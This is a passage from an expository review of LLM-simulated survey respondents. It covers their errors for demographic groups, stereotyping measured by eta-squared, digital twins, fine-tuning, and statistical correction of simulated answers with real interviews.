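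Simulated respondents can be inaccurate even on overall averages. In 2025, the survey company Verasight used models to simulate 1,500 of its human respondents. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. They also almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people did.

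Trivial choices can cause errors of this size. When Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) changed only the order of the facts they gave a model about each respondent, keeping the wording the same, the overall results could shift by ten points or more. An audit that reports a single silicon sample doesn't show this variation, so the researcher should repeat the simulation with the facts in several random orders and publish the range.

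Simulated answers were also closer to real ones when the models gave probabilities instead of choosing a single answer for each person. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. On the American questions, the divergence ranged from 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and from 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. On the World Values Survey, using probabilities reduced it from at least 0.23 to less than 0.05 for the three models that could reliably follow the format.

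If asking for probabilities works so much better, the personas may add little to the accuracy. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites an argument by Doudkin that a match with published survey results can't distinguish a model that simulates respondents from one that estimates the population's answer. A model trained on thousands of polls about Trump could estimate that answer without representing any individual voter. Relatedly, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes models as severely lacking on questions that are new to public opinion research. Verasight has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to human respondents, but the point is plausible. It matters because few people would pay to simulate a survey whose result is already public.

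Consistent results don't prove that a simulated survey is accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post about a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues, describes a survey on plant-based meat that the researchers repeated in three weekly waves. They generated 21 datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and surveyed three samples of real people. The models became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. A similar result a week later may just mean that the model has stayed the same, whereas in a survey of real people it is some evidence that the sample was large enough.

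### The groups with the largest errors

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the broadest test of simulated groups. It compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

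A model can have larger errors than the overall average and still capture differences between groups. If 48% of one group and 52% of another agree with a statement, using the average of 50% for both is off by 2 points for each group and erases the difference between them. A model that answers 44% and 56% is off by 4 points for each, but it correctly shows that the second group agrees more. However, Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so they didn't make up for their larger errors by getting the pattern right.

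The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The pattern was somewhat different in the Pew Research Center's trial of digital twins, which are simulated respondents each modeled on a real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are neither a small group nor, as a whole, a disadvantaged one, so researchers can't predict from a group's size or status alone whether a model will simulate it accurately.

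Models also simulate some combinations of characteristics poorly. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Most Black Americans vote for Democrats, so a model that relies on what usually goes with each label gets conflicting cues about a Black Republican. Kennedy and colleagues point out that this weakens the hope that models will be most useful for groups that are hard to reach. Lam and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Singapore, where another team found silicon samples most accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

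Some of the apparent error for small groups comes from the human survey, because a figure based on few respondents is imprecise. FlowingData reports that in Verasight's 2025 test, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but the error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump and 30 points for one smaller group. If 180 of the 1,500 human respondents were Black, the human figure would have a margin of error of about 7 points, too small to explain an error of 15. A group with 10 respondents would have a margin of about 31 points, so sampling error alone could produce a 30-point difference. Researchers should therefore report the number of human respondents used in each comparison.

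### How a model can both flatten and exaggerate

Researchers who say that models "flatten" groups often mean that simulated members of the same group answer too similarly, while those who say that models exaggerate usually mean that the groups differ too much from one another. Both can be true at once, and each makes a person's group look more important than it is.

A common measure of this importance is eta-squared, the share of all the variation in answers that group membership explains:

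η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The share of variation explained by group membership is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 if the group determines the answer. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 1 to 5, with average ratings of 2.8 and 3.2. The overall average is 3.0, so each group is 0.2 away from it, and the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. If the variance within each group is 0.96, the total variance is 1.00, and group membership explains 4% of it.

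| | Group averages | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4% |
| Less variety within groups | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 14% |
| Wider gap | 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 14% |
| Both changes | 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 40% |

If the variance within groups is cut to a quarter and the gap between their averages stays the same, group membership explains 14% of the variation. Doubling the gap instead has the same effect, and making both changes raises the figure to 40%. A high eta-squared therefore shows that a simulation exaggerates the importance of groups, but not whether it has pushed the groups apart or made each one too uniform.

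Chen and colleagues used the difference between the models' eta-squared (the share of variation in answers that a trait explains) and the human one as a "stereotyping index". The prompts included each American respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes toward gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among real respondents, while the simulated figure reached 67%.

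Wider gaps between groups and less variance within them can together produce numbers like these. If a model doubles the gaps and cuts the variance within groups to a quarter, as in the last row of the table, a real figure of 10% becomes 64%. The result for banks requires much more distortion. Even if the gaps were four times their real size, the variance within groups would have to fall to about an eighth of its real value.

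Those two questions are also extreme cases. For most combinations of model and format, the median index was between 3 and 14 percentage points. Part of that may be an artifact of sample size. The researchers calculated the human figures from thousands of people but the models' figures from about 100 per question, and small samples make groups look more important than they are. If seven groups with 100 members in total had identical opinions, chance differences would still make group membership appear to explain about 6% of the variation on average. Chance could therefore account for a good part of a typical index, though not for 60%.

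Larger models didn't stereotype less. When the models gave single answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys, and Llama 3.3 70B had a higher one than Llama 3.1 8B. All four are less capable than the best models of late 2026, so newer models could behave differently.

Other evidence suggests that models make both changes. Lam and colleagues found too little variation in GPT-5.4's answers. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least favorable segments of the population was two to four times too wide. A company that used the simulated answers to find the segment most in favor of something would have chosen the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. On the World Values Survey, the models also produced up to 41% of their results as large splits where real people hardly differed.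 (Chance may have widened these gaps too. If five segments of 20 people each had the same opinion, the highest and lowest would still typically differ by about 26 points on an evenly divided question. Simulated people vary less than real ones, which would reduce this effect.)

### Findings that the example does not reconcile

Ratto found that models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Different models also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The variance example can't explain the compressed differences, since reducing the variety within two groups doesn't change their averages.

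*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports an even clearer case of simulated groups being too similar. Its method, ClaimSim, is meant to draw out different points of view by having a model list several claims that a person might make about a question before choosing an answer. For half of the questions from the World Values Survey, however, all the claims reflected a single view, no matter which person the prompt described.

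The conflict might be partly due to which characteristics the prompts specified. Chen and colleagues' most extreme results concern political views, which people discuss constantly and a model can easily connect with other opinions. Ratto examined sex, age, education, race, income and employment. A model may have learned a strong stereotype of what conservatives think about gender roles but none of what people without work think about a new technology. However, Ratto also found exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, as Chen and colleagues did between countries. Nobody has found a rule that predicts whether a model will widen or narrow a particular gap, so a researcher can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking all its gaps by the same factor.

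### Combinations of answers that no real person gives

A silicon sample can have the right percentages on every question, and even the right gaps between groups, but still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the respondents to a two-question survey say yes to both questions and half say no to both. A generator that answers yes to each question with a probability of 50%, independently, gets both percentages right. But about half of its simulated respondents say yes to one question and no to the other, which no real respondent did.

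Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this fault. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They take the distance that 95% of the real people fall within and divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the most similar other real person:

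coverage gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to real)

A result of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. A higher result means the simulation has no good match for some of the real people.

The researchers used answers from 2,594 Americans in the World Values Survey and 5,453 in the 2024 ANES. They divided these respondents into groups, such as women in their thirties, whose members shared up to eight characteristics, and had each model generate 100 people for every group. The measure therefore shows how well a model covers the variety within groups. For comparison, they generated people with two simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real percentages, as in the example above. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related.

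| Generator | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, ANES | After correcting the percentages, World Values Survey | After correcting the percentages, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
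| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 | | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | | |

All six models covered the real respondents less well than independent random answers did. After the percentages on every question were corrected, the models did better than the independent answers but no better than the copula, so wrong percentages were only part of the problem.

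The comparison favors the statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. The table shows what is possible with access to real answers, not what a researcher could achieve without them. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. Using larger models, allowing more reasoning, or showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers brought some results close to or below the independent answers, but no setting beat the copula.

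Starting the comparison from the simulated people instead shows what kind of mistake a model makes. On the World Values Survey, the distance from Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people to real people was 0.72 times the distance between real people, which means that the simulated people clustered around typical sets of opinions and left out less typical ones. On the ANES, the ratio for GPT-5.4 nano was 1.17, so some of its simulated people had combinations of answers that are unusual among real voters.

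Simulated surveys usually ask each question in a new conversation, which may contribute to this. Among simulated people with the same profile, answers to different questions are then matched at random, so a simulated woman's answer on religion is related to her answer on abortion only through her profile. Fast sampling avoids this random matching, which may be one reason it did better in Lam and colleagues' test.

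### Answers from outside the group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson offer reasons for such failures in *Large language models that replace human participants*, the paper that compared four models with 3,200 people. They argue first that people seldom mention their own race or disability when they write about something else, but others mention it when writing about them. In the training text, a phrase such as "a blind person" therefore appears largely in what sighted people have written. A model told to answer as a blind person may then give an outsider's idea of what blind people think, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

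They attribute flattening to how developers train models. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so the model tends to give a group's typical answer and leave out less common ones. Third, they object to prompts that contain little besides a person's identity, because such prompts imply that this identity is the source of the person's opinions. They consider these errors particularly harmful to marginalized groups, because others have often spoken for these groups.

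Asking a model for the probability of each answer, instead of only its most likely answer, restores much of the variety that flattening removes from the population as a whole, but it doesn't make the groups accurate. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the overall distributions came very close to the real ones. But the models still overstated the importance of groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's median index on the American questions was higher with probabilities (10 points) than with single answers (8 points).

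Another reply is that the problem lies in prompts that give too little detail about each person. A model told only that someone is blind has to rely on general ideas about blind people, while one given much more information about the person may not need to. The title of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) states this position, and Argyle and colleagues' detailed backstories rest on the same idea. The reply is strongest when researchers already have detailed data on the individuals they want to simulate, and weakest for groups on which nobody has collected such data.

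Defenders can also point to uses that don't require simulating groups accurately, such as the trial runs of question wordings that Argyle and colleagues recommend. If a simulated respondent misunderstands a question, the researcher can rewrite it without making a false claim about a group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also lists comparing broad segments of the population as a potentially suitable use, but this is harder to defend because Chen and colleagues' models often picked the wrong segment.

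None of these replies answers the objection that the people concerned have had no say. Even a perfect simulation of blind people's opinions would leave blind people out of the research. This objection is serious when a government uses simulated respondents to find out whom a policy would harm, though it matters little when a company is testing the wording of a question about toothpaste.

### Simulated judges of offense and unfairness

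Some questions about fairness are about what people think, such as whether a joke is offensive or a policy is unfair. Developers of content filters usually pay people to rate texts. A silicon sample could replace these raters at little cost, but this carries a risk. Suppose a platform wants to know how many people find two jokes about a religious minority offensive, and the minority makes up 10% of its users.

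| | Members of the minority | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A, real people | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Joke A, simulated | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Joke B, real people | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Joke B, simulated | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The simulation exaggerates the difference between the groups for joke A and removes it for joke B. Its figures for all users are nearly right for both jokes, so checking the overall percentages would reveal little error. But if the platform removes jokes that more than half of any group finds offensive, using the simulated ratings would lead it to remove joke A, which most of the minority don't find offensive, and keep joke B, which most of them do.

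If the platform then uses these ratings to audit an automatic filter, the error carries over into the audit. A filter that removes joke A and keeps joke B would get a perfect score, while one that followed the minority's real opinions would be marked wrong on both. If the filter runs on a model with the same associations as the generator, its decisions will tend to match the simulated ratings because of those shared associations, not because they reflect the minority's opinions.

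A validity check can miss this kind of error. *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that researchers often test a silicon sample by checking whether it reproduces known relationships between demographic characteristics and answers, and that a model can pass by answering from the group label alone. The simulated ratings of joke A, for example, would pass a check on whether the minority objects more than others do. The paper also points out that research on algorithmic harm treats this kind of wrong comparison as a harm in itself, because it misstates what a group thinks.

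Questions about experience may be even less suitable for simulation than questions about opinions. Suppose a health agency asks people whether they could get a doctor's appointment when they needed one. If poorer people answer "no" more often, this is evidence that the service treats them worse. But Ratto found that, on some questions, models erased differences between groups in access to services and other aspects of their lives. An agency that relied on such answers could conclude that an unequal service was fair. The models' tendency not to answer "don't know" is similarly harmful, because it attributes opinions about a service to people who have never used it.

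In policy consultations, participants also decide what to talk about. In the United States, federal agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (2026) tests whether models can predict these comments. Different groups raised different concerns, and no group raised all of them. Telling a model which group to speak for barely changed what it wrote. The model spread its comments almost evenly over the parts of a proposal, while real commenters concentrated on a few.

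The models agreed most with comments from government and industry. *DOCKET* suggests that this may be partly because these groups already write in the formal language of consultations. An agency that used simulated comments to find out whom a rule might hurt would learn mostly about the concerns of organizations that can already make themselves heard.

Researchers should therefore ask members of each affected group about offense or unfairness, let them answer that they have no opinion, and report how much they disagree with each other as well as what most of them think. A small sample can be enough. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen members of the minority found joke A offensive, the margin of error would be about 9 points, small enough to show that most of the group doesn't find it offensive.

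## Giving simulated respondents more data and correcting them with real answers

Defenders of silicon samples respond to such criticism by giving the model more than a few demographic labels. They add an interview or earlier survey answers, train the model further on human data, or word the question better. Some of these measures improve the simulated answers considerably, but few studies show that the improvement extends to groups within the population. Researchers can also accept that the simulated answers are biased and use a small number of real answers to measure and subtract the bias.

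### Interviews and long questionnaires

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues provide the best evidence that richer data helps. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and other questionnaires, and repeated them two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered 150 of the General Social Survey's questions as each person, without seeing that person's answers to the questions it was predicting.

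| Information about each person | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic characteristics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based only on demographic characteristics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and the survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers.

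The extra data also made the simulated groups less uniform and less stereotyped, but their answers still varied too little and followed political ideology too closely. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real figure. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.38 in the fuller one, compared with 0.26 among the real participants.

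Park and colleagues checked whether all groups benefited by calculating the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. Some groups change their own answers more than others from one week to the next, so the target for this gap should be above zero.

| Groups compared | Gap with demographics only | Gap with interview and survey | Gap in people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
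| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

These gains don't extend to every group. With interviews alone, the gap in accuracy between racial groups doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 points, and the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points even with both sources. A simulation that is equally accurate for two groups can also misstate the difference between them. If it puts women's support for a policy 5 points too high and men's 5 points too low, its errors are the same size, but its estimate of the difference between women and men is off by 10 points.

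The method's main limit is that researchers can simulate only people they have already interviewed, so it doesn't help with groups they can't recruit. It is also expensive, although the interviews may not need to last two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

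### Digital twins on new topics

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. To create a digital twin of each person, they gave GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and demographics. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as sharing misinformation and using algorithms to hire people.

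The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means every answer matches exactly. Simulations based on 14 demographic characteristics scored 0.746, and the model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

The extra information did help the twins rank people more accurately. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, and it averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones. In their example, two similar people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. A demographic simulation gives both a 3, while the full twins give them 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

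Most of the errors fell into five patterns, which the researchers call distortions. The twins stayed too close to the model's default answers and varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied too heavily on demographics, so their answers were more like the demographic simulations' answers than the people's. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views than for others. Their answers also leaned toward certain opinions, such as greater trust in people and in technology, and were too rational and well informed.

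The twins' trust in technology is a particular problem for fairness research. They accepted hiring algorithms more readily than the real people did and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. A company that asked the twins whether its screening software was acceptable would get too favorable an answer.

The two studies' results probably differ more because of the questions than the models. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results overall. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. The interviews were less relevant to the economic games they also tested, which were played for real money.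 In those games, adding the interviews did not improve predictions, and predicting the average choice for everyone worked just as well. Researchers should therefore collect background information close to the topic of the planned survey, and test the simulation on that topic.

### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on real people's answers. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese open model. When the model had the interviews and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study. A version fine-tuned with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so fine-tuning didn't make up for knowing little about each person.

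The training data included other participants' answers to the questions the model had to predict. A researcher who already has such answers can use an ordinary statistical model instead. In the same study, decision trees trained on demographics and survey answers got 72.6% right. Ku and colleagues made a similar comparison on a Taiwanese election survey, giving models each person's answers to 28 questions. The best language model, with no training on the survey, correctly predicted 52.1% of the other answers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly predicted 58.3% after training on about 960 respondents.

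The language models did worst on the question of whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. They were right 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest, even though the prompts included answers to related questions. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this sensitive issue.

Fine-tuning has been less useful when the survey asks something new. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original answers of the people behind their twins, but this didn't improve the overall results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used models already trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's survey panel. On two other questions from the same panel, the errors were 45% and 33% of the true average, compared with 48% and 31% without the training. On a question about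 people's daily calorie intake, the training raised the error from 88% to 181%.

### Changing how the model answers

Changing the question is a much cheaper remedy. Models tend to give socially approved answers, such as support for more spending on health insurance. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tests ways to reduce this tendency, using two Llama models and GPT-4.1 mini on ten questions from the ANES, the American voter survey.

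Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, and using more neutral wording brought the results closer to the real ones for two of the three models. Encouraging the model to be sincere or to think analytically did not consistently help. Most of the improvements depended on a few questions, so they may not carry over to others. Third-person phrasing alone was the most reliable change. It reduced the excess of approved answers for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

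Chapala and colleagues compared only the overall percentages, so the study doesn't show whether any group became more accurate.

The Colgate-Palmolive study of simulated shoppers instead changed how the model answers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to rate a simulated shopper's interest in a product from 1 to 5 nearly always answered 3, while real shoppers mostly chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the model describe the shopper's interest in a sentence. They compared that sentence's embedding with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating, and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating.

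With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between simulated and real ratings from 0.26 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. It also produced the study's best-known result, that simulated shoppers reached 90% of human reliability. That figure concerns how well the simulation ranks products by their average rating:

attainment = correlation of simulated with real averages / correlation between two halves of the real sample

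For example, if two halves of the real sample agreed with a correlation of 0.7, a simulation with a correlation of 0.63 would score 90%. That score doesn't mean that 90% of the simulated shoppers gave the right answer.

How realistic the answers looked was a poor guide to how useful they were. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic information from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distribution of ratings became even more realistic, but the attainment fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated shoppers liked nearly everything, as real ones do, but their ratings were much less useful for predicting which products people preferred.

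The simulations reproduced some differences between groups. Both models gave lower ratings when they played people with money problems, which matched the real responses. GPT-4o also reproduced the lower interest of younger and older shoppers, but Gemini did not reproduce it for older ones. The simulations matched differences by gender and region less well, though neither had much effect on the real ratings. The study covered only personal-care products, so its results are weak evidence of how well simulations would work in surveys about discrimination.

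### When better methods still miss the groups

Verasight's strongest simulation, THESEUS, combined many of these improvements. It drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 real interviews, to assign each one a party, an ideology and a past vote. GPT-5.4 then reasoned about each person and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.

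The results for voting intentions and approval of Donald Trump were off by about 2 percentage points, close to the error of a real poll of the same size. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it was much larger within each political group, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model's answers for both parties were too close to an even split, which made the parties look too similar. Chen and colleagues found exaggerated political differences instead.

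Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Adding current news made most answers worse because the simulated people all moved toward the national opinion described in the news summary. Verasight published its prompts and the error for each question, so its results are easier to check.

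Questions about personal experience may be even harder for simulated respondents. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), an earlier Verasight study, compared GPT-5.2's answers to 52 questions with those of 2,000 real respondents. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 points for health care. It was about 30 points for a question on whether people had received inadequate medical care.

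Better methods improved consistency far more than accuracy in Jahn, Klinke and colleagues' repeated survey on plant-based meat. According to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, simulated respondents generated in a single batch passed 59% of the week-to-week consistency tests. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it raised this to 86%, close to real people's 87%. But on the study's scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the real answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly all simulated samples.

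### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Instead of trying to make a simulation unbiased, a researcher can measure its error on some real people and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The researcher simulates a large number of people, interviews a small random sample and simulates the interviewed people too. The corrected estimate is then

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) among the people interviewed

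Suppose 62% of a large simulated population supports a policy. A researcher interviews 400 real people and finds that 51% support it, compared with 63% of their simulated versions. The simulation overstates support among these people by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (51 − 63) = 50%.

The correction works on average even if the model is badly biased. A model that overstates support by 30 points will do so both in the large simulated population and among the simulated versions of the 400 real respondents, so the two errors cancel.

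This requires the 400 people to be a random sample of the same population, or to be weighted to match it. If they are volunteers with unusual opinions, the correction will move the estimate toward those opinions. The researcher also has to simulate them with the same model and prompt as everyone else, without using their answers to the question. Otherwise the simulation will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

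*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the idea to the difference estimator, a much older method in survey statistics. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the modern version in 2023. Broska, Howes and van Loon later introduced it to sociology as the "mixed subjects design", with language models supplying the predictions.

### How many interviews the correction saves

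The simulated answers can also make the estimate more precise, but only if they predict differences between individuals. Otherwise they add noise. To limit this, the researcher multiplies every simulated answer by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. If the simulated population is very large and the researcher interviews *n* people, then

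variance of the estimate = Var(real − λ · simulated) / n

The best weight is the correlation *r* between real and simulated answers, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. With that weight,

variance of the estimate = (1 − r²) · Var(real) / n

The variance therefore falls by the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the interviews, since 0.3² = 0.09.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Reduction in variance | Interviews needed to match 400 without simulation |
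|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 384 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |

The first row shows roughly what Peng and colleagues' digital twins would save at their average correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error in the example falls from 4.9 points to 4.7. If real and simulated answers vary equally, the best weight is 0.3, and the estimate becomes 0.3 × 62 + (51 − 0.3 × 63) = 50.7%. This is close to the 51% from the interviews alone because the simulation contributes so little.

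Using a weight of 1 here would be worse than not using the simulation, because with a correlation of 0.3 and equal variation, it would increase the variance by 40%. Krsteski and colleagues saw this happen when they corrected simulations of three survey questions with 100 human answers each. With a weight of 1, the correction reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, depending on how they produced the simulated answers. With the best weight, it increased the effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case.

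Their results for bias look much better. With the best weight, the correction reduced average errors from 35–86% of the true value to 3–5%. But nearly all of that improvement came from the 100 human answers. The simulation increased the effective sample size so little that the average of those answers alone would have been almost as accurate. A fair test of a corrected simulation compares it with the real answers alone, not with the uncorrected simulation. Krsteski and colleagues also found that researchers with few human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning.

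Wei and Zhu tested the method on a larger scale, with 83 questions from two American surveys and census data on a much larger population. Ordinary statistical predictions increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. An extra 7% is still useful when interviews are expensive and predictions cost little, but it is far from enough to replace respondents.

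### Why each group needs its own correction

An overall correction can fix the total but leave the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 40 of the 400 people interviewed belong to a minority, and the model simulates the minority and the majority identically.

| | Majority (360 people) | Minority (40 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulated population | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Simulated versions of those interviewed | 63% | 63% | 63% |
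| Real answers | 49% | 69% | 51% |
| Estimate with one correction for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate with a separate correction for each group | 48% | 68% | 50% |

The simulation is 14 points too high for the majority and 6 points too low for the minority. The overall correction subtracts 12 points from both groups, so they appear to agree. Correcting each group separately gives the same total but shows a 20-point gap.

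The estimate for the minority is still imprecise because it depends on only 40 real people, whose answers alone have a margin of error of about 14 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the simulation saves 9% of the interviews, fewer than four for this group, and the margin remains close to 14 points. Simulating another million members of the minority wouldn't change this. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the researcher would need about 330 interviews without the simulation or 300 with it.

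The saving may be even smaller for groups that a model represents poorly. If the correlation is 0.1 for the minority, the simulation saves 1% of the interviews. The researcher also has to estimate the best weight for each group, which is difficult with 40 people, and a bad estimate can cancel out such a small gain. The method therefore helps least with small groups, where researchers most want to avoid recruiting more people.

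Comparisons between groups can benefit less than overall figures do. Wei and Zhu found smaller gains for regression coefficients than for averages, and they warn that predictions that improve an average may do little for an "adjusted demographic association", such as the difference in health between Black and white people of the same age and income. Fairness studies often set out to measure differences of this kind.

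The sensible response is to interview more people from small groups than their share of the population, then weight the results to match the population. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) deals with the related problem of dividing a fixed number of human answers among several survey questions before collecting any. The same reasoning applies to groups. Interviews are most useful where the simulation predicts individual answers worst, which is likely to include groups about which the model has little information.

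### Comparing synthetic subjects with human-written ones

An audit of hiring software can use real data in much the same way. The auditor runs the test on the synthetic résumés and on a smaller set written by people, then compares the gaps between groups in the two sets. The human set could again be older résumés with randomly assigned names. For a chatbot, the auditor would compare the simulated conversations with real people's conversations on the same tasks.

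The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference between the two gaps would disqualify the synthetic set. This limit should be smaller than the smallest gap the audit needs to detect. For example, if a bias of 2 points out of 100 would matter, the auditor might allow a difference of at most 1 point.

Auditors should accept the synthetic set only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps lies within the limit. Checking that the gaps don't differ significantly isn't enough, because a very small human set has such a wide margin of error that it would almost always pass. In the following invented example, the two gaps differ by 0.3 points, the gap within a human-written pair has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the synthetic set is large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

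| Human-written pairs | Margin of error | Interval for the difference | Result with a limit of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | −1.9 to +2.5 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.8 | −0.5 to +1.1 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.2 to +0.8 | Accept |

If the difference were 2 points with 400 pairs, the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8, and the auditor would have to reject the synthetic set. If the result is undecided, the auditor needs more human-written résumés or should rely on those already collected. The auditor also has to repeat the comparison for each protected attribute, because a generator that avoids stereotypes about sex may still add them about disability.

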